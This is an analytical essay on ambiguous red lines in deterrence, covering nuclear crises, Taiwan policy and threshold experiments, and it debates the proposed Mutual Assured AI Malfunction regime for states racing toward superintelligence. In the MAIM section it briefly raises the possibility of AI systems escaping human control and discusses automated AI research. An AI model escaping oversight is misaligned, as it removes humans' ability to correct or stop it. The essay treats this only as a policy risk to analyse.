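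Brinkmanship depends on leaders believing that a war could start without anyone choosing it. *Deterrence theory* questions whether a war could start this way. The usual example is the First World War, but the historian Marc Trachtenberg found little evidence that events got out of control in July 1914. This is a serious objection to the example but a weaker one to the theory, because nuclear-armed submarines and false missile warnings did not exist in 1914. The episode aboard B-59 suggests how a nuclear war might start without orders, but a leader who thinks the chance of this is negligible has little reason to give way.

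A government can also try to achieve its goals while keeping the risk of escalation low. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a challenger can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent if it has a conventional option that would succeed without reaching the level of escalation it wants to avoid. Such a plan depends on how accurately the challenger estimates the point at which the opponent would escalate.

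### An unknown line somewhere in ten steps

In brinkmanship, the defender runs a risk to make its threat believable, whereas an unknown threshold means the challenger runs a risk each time it goes further.

Suppose that a challenger can advance in ten steps, and that exactly one of them, equally likely to be any of the ten, will trigger the response. Each safe step gains 5. The step that crosses the threshold gains nothing, costs *L* and ends the advance. After *k* safe steps, 10 − *k* steps remain, and the chance that the next one is the wrong one is 1/(10 − *k*). The next step is worth taking if

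5(9 − *k*) > *L*.

If *L* is 50, not even the first step is worth taking, since the left-hand side is only 45. If *L* is 28, the fourth step is just worth taking (30 against 28), but the fifth is not (25 against 28). The challenger therefore plans to stop after four steps, which together carry a 40 per cent chance of triggering the response.

If both sides knew the threshold, the challenger would stop just short of it. The two sides would not collide, but the defender would concede every step before the threshold, an average of four and a half steps.

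| What the challenger knows | *L* | Steps it is willing to take | Safe steps on average | Chance of triggering the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the threshold is | 28 or 50 | All those short of the line | 4.5 | 0% |
| That there is one among the ten steps | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| That there is one among the ten steps | 28 | 4 | 3 | 40% |
| That there is an even chance of one | 50 | 9 | 6.75 | 45% |

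When the punishment is severe, the unclear threshold is better for the defender in every respect. (MAIM's proponents make a related argument for leaving its trigger vague.) When the punishment is milder, ambiguity still reduces the average advance from four and a half steps to three, but it also creates a 40 per cent chance of the clash both sides wanted to avoid.

In the last row of the table, the challenger suspects that the threat may be a bluff and that no step would provoke a response. The first step then carries a risk of only 5 per cent. Because each safe step makes a bluff seem more likely, the risk rises slowly, reaching about 9 per cent at the tenth step, where the challenger is indifferent between stopping and going on. He can therefore take nine steps, with a 45 per cent chance of triggering the response, under a punishment that had previously prevented any advance. So a vague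 threshold can deter a challenger who is sure that a line exists, but it is dangerous if it makes him doubt that.

### Taking a little at a time

Schelling used the term "salami tactics" for advancing in small steps, none of them large enough to be worth a war. A fait accompli is a gain that one side seizes before the other can stop it, leaving the other to accept the loss or escalate. The two overlap, but a fait accompli need not be gradual. War on the Rocks cites the example of Egypt, which nationalised the whole Suez Canal at once in 1956.

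The political scientist Dan Altman thinks that attempts to get around red lines explain crises better than contests of nerve do. His *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015) describes a challenger looking for gaps in the defender's red lines and taking as much as it can without firing on the other side. Both sides did this in the Berlin Blockade, one of his two case studies. In June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads and railways to the western sectors of the city, leaving the Western powers to choose between giving up Berlin and forcing a way through. They flew supplies in instead, so the Soviet Union would have had to shoot down their aircraft to stop them.

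Altman's data on territorial crises since 1918 also show that states gained territory far more often by seizing it than by threatening its owner into handing it over. Two-thirds of the seizures were in grey areas, either islands between two countries or places with an ambiguous border. His later book, *Taking Territory*, finds that large conquests have become rarer since 1945 but small ones have persisted, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026).

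These figures suggest that vague lines invite encroachment, but they do not prove it. States may leave a line vague because the land is worth little to them, in which case they would have been slow to defend it anyway. Another article in War on the Rocks points out that most of the cases involve small islands or rugged, thinly populated land. The theory also assumes that both sides are reluctant to use force first. South Asian Voices' *Advancing without Attacking in India-Pakistan Conflict Dynamics* argues that it fails for India and Pakistan, because both have used force when they saw an opportunity.

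A precise line also has a weakness, because a state can make progress that the line does not cover. Altman and Miller examine the limits that governments set on other countries' nuclear programmes, such as bans on enriching uranium or on building or testing a weapon, and ask how a state could advance its programme around each. For example, in 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a red line on a diagram of a bomb at the United Nations. It marked the point where Iran would have enough medium-enriched uranium for one weapon once it had enriched it further. Iran kept its stock below that amount by converting some of the material into another form, but it went on installing centrifuges that would let it enrich uranium faster later.

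In slides for NSI (2018), a research company, Altman said a miscalculated seizure was probably the most likely route to an American war with Russia or China. He thought a clear declaration was "no panacea" and that tripwires were often the best protection. A tripwire is a force too small to stop an attack, but which an attacker would have to fight. The Western garrisons in Berlin were tripwires. They made the threshold obvious without a definition, because a Soviet commander would know whether he was firing on American soldiers. Altman added that deploying a tripwire can itself provoke the other side.

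The war in Ukraine shows how hard it is to learn from steps that turned out to be safe. Western governments supplied tanks, then F-16 aircraft and longer-range missiles, although each had looked like a possible Russian red line. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours military restraint, reported in 2024 that President Zelensky and some Western commentators had concluded that escalation was no longer a serious worry. By the reasoning in the ten-step example, that conclusion is partly right if Russia may have been bluffing and badly wrong if it has a red line further on, and the safe steps so far are consistent with either.

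Nigel Gould-Davies, a specialist on Russia, objects to the metaphor of red lines. He argues that governments rarely have fixed limits, and that what they say they would not accept, or even believe they would not, can change quickly. If he is right, some thresholds are unclear because nobody has decided where they are. A rival cannot discover such a threshold by spying, and the rival's own behaviour may help determine where it ends up.

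### The commitment trap

Before the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted to deter Iraq from using chemical or biological weapons. President George H. W. Bush decided privately that he would not answer such an attack with nuclear weapons, but he left the question open in public, a policy that his secretary of state, James Baker, called "calculated ambiguity". Baker later wrote that he had deliberately given Iraq's foreign minister the impression that nuclear retaliation was possible.

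Iraq did not use its chemical or biological weapons, and the head of its military intelligence later said that the nuclear threat was the reason. Sagan is cautious about this explanation. Presenting Iraq as the victim of nuclear threats could win sympathy abroad, and it was more dignified for the regime to say that it had spared its people than that its leaders had feared for themselves. Baker had also threatened far more plainly to remove those leaders from power, which could have been enough to deter them. Bush's letter to Saddam Hussein said that he would not tolerate chemical or biological attacks, terrorism, or the destruction of Kuwait's oil fields, and Iraq did the last two anyway.

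*Iraq versus the United States*, a book chapter that draws on captured records of private conversations among Iraqi officials, reports that the officials prepared for a nuclear strike in case they had misjudged the threshold. So they took the threat seriously but went to war anyway, and seem to have treated the uncertainty as a risk to manage.

Sagan's main objection applies even if the threat worked. Most of what makes a threat believable, such as the interests at stake and the consequences of carrying it out, exists before a leader makes the threat. Making it adds credibility mainly because the leader would lose face by not following through. The threat therefore pushes him towards an act he might otherwise reject. Sagan calls this the "commitment trap".

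A leader who makes a vague threat can still feel bound to act on it, as Kennedy did in 1962. In September he warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba, without saying what he would do. Moscow had already decided to send them. In October he told his advisers that he should have said the previous month that "we don't care", but because he had said the opposite, he thought doing nothing would increase the danger.

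Invented numbers can illustrate Sagan's argument. Suppose that without a nuclear threat there is a 10 per cent chance of a chemical attack, and a 5 per cent chance that the president would respond to one with nuclear weapons. The overall chance of nuclear use is then 0.5 per cent. If a threat cuts the chance of an attack to 4 per cent but raises the chance of a nuclear response to one to 50 per cent, the overall chance of nuclear use quadruples to 2 per cent.

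Supporters of calculated ambiguity reply that vagueness leaves the president a way out. Bush took it when he did not retaliate with nuclear weapons for the burning oil fields. Sagan answers that the United States "cannot have it both ways", because a threat that is easy to abandon adds little to deterrence. He seems right about the average effect, but an attacker may still fear a small chance of nuclear retaliation even though the president is free to respond differently. Bush's decision also shows that a vague warning need not bind a president as tightly as Kennedy felt bound.

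Ambiguity is also hard for a large government to maintain. In 1998 the head of US Strategic Command told reporters that, under US policy, nuclear weapons "will be used" against rogue states that used weapons of mass destruction. The press reported this as the official position, although it was not. After Bush and his colleagues revealed in their memoirs that they had never intended to use nuclear weapons, any later president who wanted others to believe such a threat had a reason to make it more explicit.

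Vague threats can also make a rival's weapons more dangerous. Evidence from the Gulf War suggests that Saddam feared a nuclear strike on Baghdad and authorized a special unit to respond to one with chemical and biological weapons. Sagan worried that its officers might act on a false report of a strike. He wanted Washington to promise a devastating conventional response instead, which it could carry out without regret.

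Many governments state the demand clearly but leave the punishment vague. T. Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Valentin Krustev compiled data on economic sanctions from 1971 to 2000, in which 74 per cent of threats were specific about the demand and only 47 per cent about the punishment. A clear demand gives a rival fewer gaps to exploit, while a vague punishment leaves the leader some choice about how to respond. Kennedy's warnings about Cuba took this form, so the approach does not reliably avoid the trap.

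### Israel's silence and America's hedge

Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and says only that it will not be the first to introduce them to the Middle East. This policy of opacity leaves both its capability and its threshold officially unclear.

In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008), Baliga and Sjöström model a related case, in which a big power might attack a small power that may have weapons of mass destruction. The small power can refuse inspections, so the big power can't be sure whether it is armed. This doubt gives an unarmed country some of the protection that real weapons would provide, so it has less reason to build them. But the big power may mistakenly attack an unarmed country or spare an armed one.

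The model fits Iraq better than Israel. Saddam told American interrogators after his capture that he had not wanted Iran to learn how weak Iraq was. Doubt about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction was useful against Iran, but it also helped to bring about the American invasion of 2003. The invading forces found no stockpiles of these weapons.

Israel's silence about its nuclear weapons does little to hide them, since few governments doubt that they exist. But it avoids an open acknowledgement, which would make their existence common knowledge in Lewis's sense. Arab governments can therefore know about the arsenal without having to respond to an announcement, and the United States can avoid a dispute over its own policy against the spread of nuclear weapons. The arsenal still deters each rival because that rival's own belief that the weapons exist is enough.

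The Gulf War gives limited evidence of how well Israel's nuclear opacity deters attacks. Iraq fired about 40 conventionally armed missiles at Israel. Its use of only conventional warheads fits the idea that Israel's arsenal deterred chemical attacks, and Dick Cheney, then the American defence secretary, had publicly raised the possibility of unconventional Israeli retaliation. But Iraq also wanted to provoke Israel into joining the war, because that might have split the Arab states from the American-led coalition. Opacity did not stop the missile attacks, which Iraq judged to be below the nuclear threshold.

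American policy on Taiwan is clearer about the threshold than about the response. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 declares that any attempt to settle the island's future by force, or by a boycott or embargo, would be "of grave concern" to the United States. The act requires the United States to keep the capacity to resist such an attempt, but does not oblige it to fight.

This ambiguity is meant to deter Beijing from attacking, since the United States might intervene, and Taipei from declaring independence, since the United States might stay out of a war that Taipei had provoked. Richard Haass and David Sacks argued in *American Support for Taiwan Must Be Unambiguous* that China had become too strong for ambiguity to be enough, and that Washington should say it would respond to an attack. Such a promise would probably make Beijing think American intervention more likely. But it might also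 weaken Washington's assurance that it does not support permanent separation, and if Beijing expects to lose Taiwan anyway, it has less to gain by waiting.

Presidents have also blurred the policy. Joe Biden said several times that American forces would defend Taiwan, and each time his officials said that nothing had changed. In February 2025 Trump declined to comment on whether China would take Taiwan by force while he was president. Kinmen and Matsu, small islands just off the Chinese coast that Taipei governs, are a grey area of the kind Altman describes. The Act defines Taiwan as the main island and the nearby Pescadores, and does not mention them. Seizing one of them would test American resolve in a place where the law gives little guidance.

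The absence of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan since 1979 is weak evidence that ambiguity deters one, because China lacked the ships and aircraft to attempt it for much of that time.

### Experiments with uncertain thresholds

Historical cases usually differ in several respects, so it is hard to isolate the effect of an unclear threshold. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg isolated it in a laboratory experiment for *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012). Their interest was in how countries try to avoid a climate catastrophe, which is a different problem from deterring an enemy.

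Students in Germany played in groups of ten. Each could contribute up to 20 chips to a common pool. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the other ten cost a euro each. Every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each member. If the group reached a threshold of 150 chips, it avoided a disaster that would cost each member 15 euros. Players could announce nonbinding targets and pledges before contributing. In some groups the loss was uncertain, anywhere between 10 and 20 euros. In others the threshold was uncertain, anywhere between 100 and 200 chips.

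Most groups that knew the threshold avoided the disaster, and uncertainty about the loss made little difference. When the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed, and contributions usually fell short of even 100 chips.

The incentives explain much of this. When the threshold is known and the group is at exactly 150 chips, each member has a strong reason not to withdraw one, because that would cost the member 15 euros. When the threshold is uncertain, each chip above 100 reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the person who pays for it, plus the usual 5 cents, but a chip from the expensive half costs a euro, so each member does better by leaving the expense to the others.

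The width of the range also matters. In the same game, if the threshold might lie anywhere between 145 and 155, each chip in that range reduces the risk by ten percentage points, which is worth 1.55 euros to its contributor, more than the chip costs. The incentive disappears once the range is wider than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested different ranges in *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014) and found a similar divide, with groups often avoiding disaster when the range was narrow but almost never when it was wide.

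The laboratory result does not show that vague thresholds weaken deterrence in the same way. Cooperation collapsed because each of the ten people hoped the others would pay. A single player who controlled all the chips and suffered the whole loss would gain 2 euros from each extra chip, and would buy all 200 to be safe. The same uncertainty would make this player as cautious as possible, like the challenger in the ten-step example who faces a loss of 50 and never moves. The experiment also differs from deterrence because the disaster followed automatically once a group fell short. A government may be bluffing or change its mind, and a challenger who suspects this has a reason to keep going that the students did not have.

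The experiments are more relevant when several rivals move towards the same danger, and each keeps the gains from its own steps while all share the loss. Two nuclear powers raising their alert levels in a crisis are in roughly that position. If neither knows how much further they can escalate before disaster, each may leave it to the other to stop.

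## How would deterrence between AI powers work, and what must be known for it?

States racing to build superintelligence may be approaching a shared danger without knowing how close it is. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which the threat of sabotage would hold these states back. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Their strategy also includes keeping AI chips away from terrorists and keeping up with rivals, but MAIM is the part that draws on Cold War deterrence.

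### Why would a state sabotage a rival's AI?

Suppose one state builds a superintelligence. If it keeps control of the system, it could develop new weapons faster than anyone else could respond, perhaps including weapons that disable nuclear arsenals. If it loses control, the system endangers everyone, including the state's allies. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that both outcomes threaten other states' survival, so those states would disable the project instead of waiting to see which one occurred.

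If this is right, a state does not need to know whether AI can be controlled. Let *c* be the chance that the rival keeps control, *A* the loss to other states if it does, and *B* their loss if it does not. The expected loss is

*cA* + (1 − *c*)*B*.

If *A* and *B* are both 1,000, the expected loss is 1,000 whatever *c* is. But if *A* is only 10, the expected loss is about 20 when *c* is 99 per cent and 505 when it is 50 per cent. A state would then have to judge how well its rival can control AI, which is much harder to know.

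Several critics doubt that *A* is so large. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not make a nuclear first strike reliable. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its systems from networks, and the attacker could not test its plan beforehand. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney, April 2025) adds that AI may improve too gradually for anyone to gain a large lead, and that a rival could steal the leader's model.

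Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that a state only a few months ahead could quickly leave its rivals far behind during an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their successors. They also thought that no promise of peaceful use would satisfy a government in Moscow. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) is more hopeful about promises, and suggests that making other states more confident that the leader would not trample them might be enough to prevent a war.

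MAIM also requires that states can stop a rival's project. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the largest projects are very vulnerable. Their datacentres are huge and give off so much heat that they would be hard to put underground. Most AI companies have weak security, and the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money, which would slow the projects down.

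There is now some evidence that datacentres are vulnerable to physical attack. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) reports that on 1 March 2026 Iran deliberately targeted two Amazon datacentres in the United Arab Emirates, and that debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain. But neither the Emirates nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons, so the attack is poor evidence of what a state would do to a nuclear-armed rival.

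The proposal arranges possible responses on an escalation ladder, starting with espionage to find out what a rival is building. The ladder then rises through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on datacentres to hostilities that spread beyond AI. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) favour deterrence over racing because they think it slows both sides' AI development rather than speeding it up. They stress that physical strikes are meant as a last resort, but warn that better security could one day make covert sabotage and cyberattacks impossible, leaving states able to threaten only missile strikes. They think this would be dangerously unstable.

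Sabotage deters mainly by denial, because it makes the bid for superintelligence likely to fail. Suppose that a bid costs *K* and would bring a gain of *V*, that rivals stop it with probability *s*, and that being stopped brings a further loss of *E* if the conflict escalates. The bid is not worth making if

*s* > (*V* − *K*)/(*V* + *E*).

If *V* is 1,000, *K* is 50 and *E* is zero, the builder will be deterred only if it thinks rivals have more than a 95 per cent chance of stopping it. A 1 per cent chance of retaliation was enough in the earlier nuclear example, because the attacker risked losing far more than it could gain, whereas a failed AI project loses its owner little more than the money spent. Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND similarly objected that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI project as by having a rival wreck it. If the builder also fears losing 1,000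 through escalation, the required chance falls to about 48 per cent. The most severe steps on the escalation ladder may therefore provide much of the deterrence, even if no state ever takes them.

### Can a deterrent work if nobody recognises it?

Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM as the default, meaning that it already exists because states can spy on and sabotage one another's AI projects. They say it can bring stability without long treaty negotiations, but only if states "collectively recognize their strategic situation". They set a stronger condition for maintaining the regime, which is that each side's readiness to act "must be common knowledge".

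These claims are compatible only if "MAIM" means different things in different places. Mutual vulnerability can exist without anyone noticing it, but it deters states only if they notice it. The outcome depends on what both the state building the AI and its rival believe.

| Builder expects sabotage? | Rival sees the project as a grave threat? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The builder may hold back |
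| Yes | No | The builder may hold back, although nobody would have acted |
| No | Yes | The builder goes ahead, and the rival's sabotage surprises it |
| No | No | The builder goes ahead and nobody interferes |

The most dangerous case is when only the rival sees the builder's AI project as a threat. The builder thinks it is doing ordinary research, so an attack on its datacentres looks unprovoked. The attack stops the work, at least for a while, but it isn't deterrence, because the builder didn't know it was risking an attack.

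History offers more examples of secret sabotage than of deterrence by sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which agrees that a regime of threatened sabotage "may be a default", cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and later cyberattacks on the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea. The attackers in these cases hid their plans and wanted to delay an existing programme. None of the targets was a nuclear superpower. The examples show that states sabotage dangerous projects, but they don't show that a state will give one up because it expects sabotage.

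Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell whether MAIM describes how states will behave or recommends how they should. Beneath their post, an unnamed commenter defended the paper but admitted that it could have been clearer. In the commenter's view, the descriptive claim is that states can already cripple one another's AI projects and would have reason to do so if a rival got far ahead. The normative claim, the commenter said, is that states should keep the projects vulnerable as technology changes, for example by not moving datacentres underground. Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja called the default "unstructured preemption" and presented MAIM's measures as a way to turn it into deterrence. Their position is easier to defend than the original wording, but in taking it they concede that the default is not yet a stable deterrent.

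Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to think in these terms so far. He reports that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as building the best model. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as it remains theoretical. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But they think either might take that risk if a rival's AI was visibly undergoing rapid self-improvement, as the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba.

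Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on AI companies or prepare cyberattacks, since that is their job, and that many analysts in Washington already understand the stakes. They assume that Chinese analysts do too. They are probably right about the agencies, but an agency's secret preparations do not deter a foreign leader who has never heard of them. Deterrence depends on whether the people who could stop an AI project expect a rival to attack it.

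Spreading that expectation carries a risk. In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask when the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most mental tasks) could tempt states to go to war. In his newsletter Import AI (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, concluded from RAND's work that the race makes war more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI. He inferred that advisers must choose between warning governments and hoping that the technology brings stability when it arrives. The choice is awkward because, as the table shows, persuading only the builder's government could prevent a clash, whereas persuading only its rival's could cause one.

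It is also unclear how much knowledge "collectively recognize" requires. Two governments could reach the same conclusion separately, which would be mutual knowledge. A published paper adds little to this, because officials in both capitals can read it without learning whether the other government accepts the argument.

The builder's own expectation of sabotage is enough to deter it, so deterrence does not require common knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues instead want common knowledge to keep a government from misreading a limited act of sabotage and escalating needlessly. If a cyberattack shuts down a datacentre, for example, the victim has to decide whether the attacker wanted to stop an AI project or was preparing for war. Unless the attacker is confident that the victim will see the attack as limited, it has reason to put its own forces on alert, and the victim may take the alert as proof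 of preparation for war. Higher-order beliefs therefore matter most once deterrence has failed and one side has begun to escalate.

### Seven features of nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that they think made MAD work and ask whether MAIM has a counterpart to each. They find that four are missing and three are uncertain. The third column below adds how well each feature held during the Cold War.

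| Feature of MAD | Wildeford and Delaney on AI | In the Cold War |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | Missing: progress is gradual and nobody has said how much is too much | Clear for an attack on the homeland, less clear for a war in Europe |
| A clear view of an incoming attack | Missing: states could hide projects, and it is hard to judge what an AI can do | Partial: warning systems also reported attacks that were not happening |
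| Clear attribution | Missing: an AI could imitate another country's methods | Mostly true with only two superpowers |
| The ability to retaliate survives a first strike | Uncertain: nobody knows what future AI attacks could do | Probably true, but Soviet leaders had doubts |
| Retaliation is very likely to succeed | Uncertain: sabotage may fail, and owners can rebuild datacentres | True once both sides had large arsenals and few interceptors |
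| It is very hard to lose control of the weapons | Uncertain: AI systems might escape human control | Mostly true, with alarming exceptions in 1962 |
| Strong mutual understanding | Missing: states do not yet follow MAIM principles | Partial: both accepted that their cities were exposed, but not the same doctrine |

The missing features all concern knowledge. A state has to know what counts as an attack, see it coming, identify the attacker and understand what will follow. The uncertain features are mainly physical, since they depend on whether forces survive, strikes succeed and weapons stay under control. Wildeford and Delaney's case against MAIM is therefore strongest on what states would know. Governments could in principle supply some of that knowledge by talking to each other, but talking would not make sabotage more effective.

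MAD did not fully have all seven features either. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) cites "numerous occasions" when an American or Soviet system wrongly reported a nuclear attack, and Soviet officials' fear of an American first strike shows that the two sides' understanding was weak. Even the ability of nuclear forces to survive an attack is not permanently assured. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, advanced AI will help states find submarines and mobile missiles, but it will also help their owners hide them with decoys and false signals.

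MAIM could therefore work even if some of the seven were missing. But nuclear deterrence could work despite gaps in knowledge because each government had forces that would survive a first strike, which let it wait. Under MAIM, governments would need a similar reason to wait.

The comparison is also flawed because the AI counterpart of a nuclear attack changes from row to row. In the rows on the red line and visibility, it is a rival's development of AI. In the row on attribution, it is an attack carried out by AI. The row on the success of retaliation compares a nuclear reply to sabotage of a datacentre. The commenter who defended MAIM raised part of this problem, noting that MAIM is about attacks on AI projects, not attacks by AI. A government usually knows which country owns the project it wants to stop, so it does not need to trace an attacker before it acts.

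"Strong mutual understanding" also requires less than its name suggests. Wildeford and Delaney define it as the would-be first striker knowing about the other six features and so expecting devastating retaliation. Only one party has to hold that belief. If each side might strike first, both must hold it, but neither needs to know that the other does. On this definition, MAD needed mutual knowledge at most. Elsewhere in the same critique, however, they refer to common knowledge, warning that distrust between the United States and China makes it harder to achieve.

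### Acting before an attack

Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025 that the list judges MAIM by the wrong standard. They argue that a state retaliates after an attack under MAD but acts beforehand under MAIM, as they say the United States has done against Iran's nuclear programme. They call this pre-emption, but in standard strategic terms it is closer to prevention, because the aim is to stop a rival from becoming stronger. The original paper also speaks of "preventive sabotage". Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that MAIM needs neither a secure second strike nor attribution, because a state can expect to lose its project without knowing who would wreck it.

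They are right that sabotage does not depend on forces that survive a first strike. Wrecking a rival's datacentre does not stop the rival from wrecking yours. But secure forces also made it safe to wait, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows what happens without that protection. If *π* is the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the rival, *D* the damage from retaliation if it does not, and *I* the cost of the strike, attacking pays only if the gain is larger than

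(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*.

With *I* at 10 and *D* at 1,000, an attacker with a 5 per cent chance of success would need a gain of more than 19,200. In the paper's model of an AI race, holding back does not make a catastrophe less likely, because the rival may cause one anyway, so the scale of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision to go ahead. MAIM tries to restore a reason for restraint by threatening to sabotage any state that goes ahead, but the sabotage has to come before the AI is finished. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues objected that a state that finished its AI first could prevent the attack altogether.

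A government under nuclear threat could wait until warheads had landed and still retaliate. A government relying on MAIM has to act on a forecast. Suppose it puts the chance that a rival's project will soon bring decisive strategic advantage at *d*, that this would cost it *L*, and that sabotage would cost it *a* and succeed with probability *s*. Sabotage is worthwhile if

*d* > *a*/(*sL*).

Let *L* be 1,000 and *s* be 80 per cent. If a government would lose 40 through covert sabotage, it should act once *d* passes 5 per cent. If it would lose 400 through a missile strike, because the rival has nuclear weapons, the threshold is 50 per cent. So covert sabotage is worth using on weak evidence. If estimates of *d* are accurate, 19 out of 20 projects attacked at the 5 per cent threshold would never have given their owners such an advantage.

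An AI builder has a harder problem than a nuclear attacker. In the simplest nuclear model, the attacker knew whether it was about to launch and had to estimate only how the defender would respond. Under MAIM, in Hendrycks and Khoja's account, a rival sabotages a project whenever it perceives the project as an imminent threat. The builder must therefore also estimate what a foreign government believes about the builder's laboratories, and that belief may rest on poor intelligence or on boasts that a company made to investors. Because the builder has to guess which of its acts will seem dangerous, a higher-order belief is part of the trigger.

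The same difficulty weakens assurance. A state that avoids dangerous research gains safety only if its rival can see that it has. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, the RAND analyst Karl Mueller warns that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whatever it can really do. A government could therefore lose its datacentres because a rival believed in a capability that never existed.

Intelligence agencies have struggled to persuade leaders even when they had physical evidence. After the Soviet Union's first nuclear test in 1949, American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles from the air. According to the Modern War Institute essay, some senior Americans still did not believe, or did not want to believe, that their monopoly had ended, and there will probably be no equivalent of those particles when the first superintelligence appears. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence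 Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) raises a similar concern. Mazarr and his colleagues feared that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In his own essay, Mazarr argues that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD", because secure retaliation had made first strikes futile, whereas MAIM makes them official policy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the same Cold War experience to recommend resilience.

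Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could lead to early or mistaken attacks, but they blame the race for superintelligence rather than MAIM, since states would fear one another's projects even if nobody had proposed MAIM. This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but a weaker defence of the claim that MAIM is a stable default, because states would still have poor visibility under it.

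They also argue that a vague threat can deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested this by taking down the American power grid, though rivals may have had other reasons for leaving it alone. As in the example of the ten steps, a vague line can stop a challenger who is sure that it exists and fears a severe response. Few governments seem sure that any line exists in AI. The line could also move as the threatening government's fears change, so a step that was safe last year might not be safe today.

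Hendrycks and Khoja's answer on attribution holds for the decision to start a project but not for what happens later. They say that if talks fail, early sabotage can itself signal that the builder has crossed a line. For that to work, the builder must realise that somebody sabotaged its project and have some idea who did it and why, which covert sabotage tries to hide. If an AI system performs badly after training, its developers may blame a fault in their own code and start again.

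## Can rivals tell when AI development has crossed a threshold?

MAIM's main example of a threshold is an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks has given the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He and Khoja do not count today's research, in which AI only helps human researchers. Hendrycks expects a recursion to take months and thinks other states could notice and disrupt it.

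### Three tests for a red line

David Abecassis works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to frontier AI development. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he argues that a red line works only if nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing it, and if the state making the threat can monitor the line and communicate it clearly. His example of an act to deter, an invasion of Taiwan, meets these conditions fairly well. China could not invade without sending a fleet, satellites would probably detect the fleet gathering, and everyone knows what an invasion is.

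An intelligence recursion does worse. The unwanted action is building AI that would upset the balance of power, and a state might manage that without ever making its research fully autonomous. Suppose that research consists of tasks done one after another, and that AI does a share *x* of them in almost no time while people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes faster by a factor of

1/(1 − *x*).

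If AI does half the work, research goes twice as fast. If it does 90 per cent, a year's research takes about five weeks, yet people still do a tenth of the work, so nobody has crossed a threshold set at full automation. Real research would speed up less, because experiments also take computing time. But METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has raised the same problem. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises the AI company Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up substantially before full automation.

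Abecassis also thinks the line comes too late. In debates about nuclear weapons, "breakout" means moving quickly from a permitted programme to a bomb. He uses the word for the gap between acceptable uses of AI, such as writing software without supervision, and a decisive advantage, such as a cyberweapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal. He considers this gap so short that a rival would need extremely accurate monitoring and a very fast response. A builder could also approach the line in small steps, known as salami tactics, because each new model speeds up research a little more and no single model clearly justifies an attack.

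An earlier threshold would be harder to define. A model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too, whether or not its developers intended that. A ban on models capable of running a recursion might therefore forbid the next ordinary programming assistant. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep the benefits of safe AI, so they need a threshold that separates ordinary programming from running a recursion, even though the same model may be able to do both.

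### Can developers find the line themselves?

Abecassis pointed out in 2025 that developers could not predict how good their next model would be at tasks such as finding software flaws, and that they can make a model considerably more capable after training it. Evidence from 2026 suggests that developers also struggle to measure how much their existing models speed up their research.

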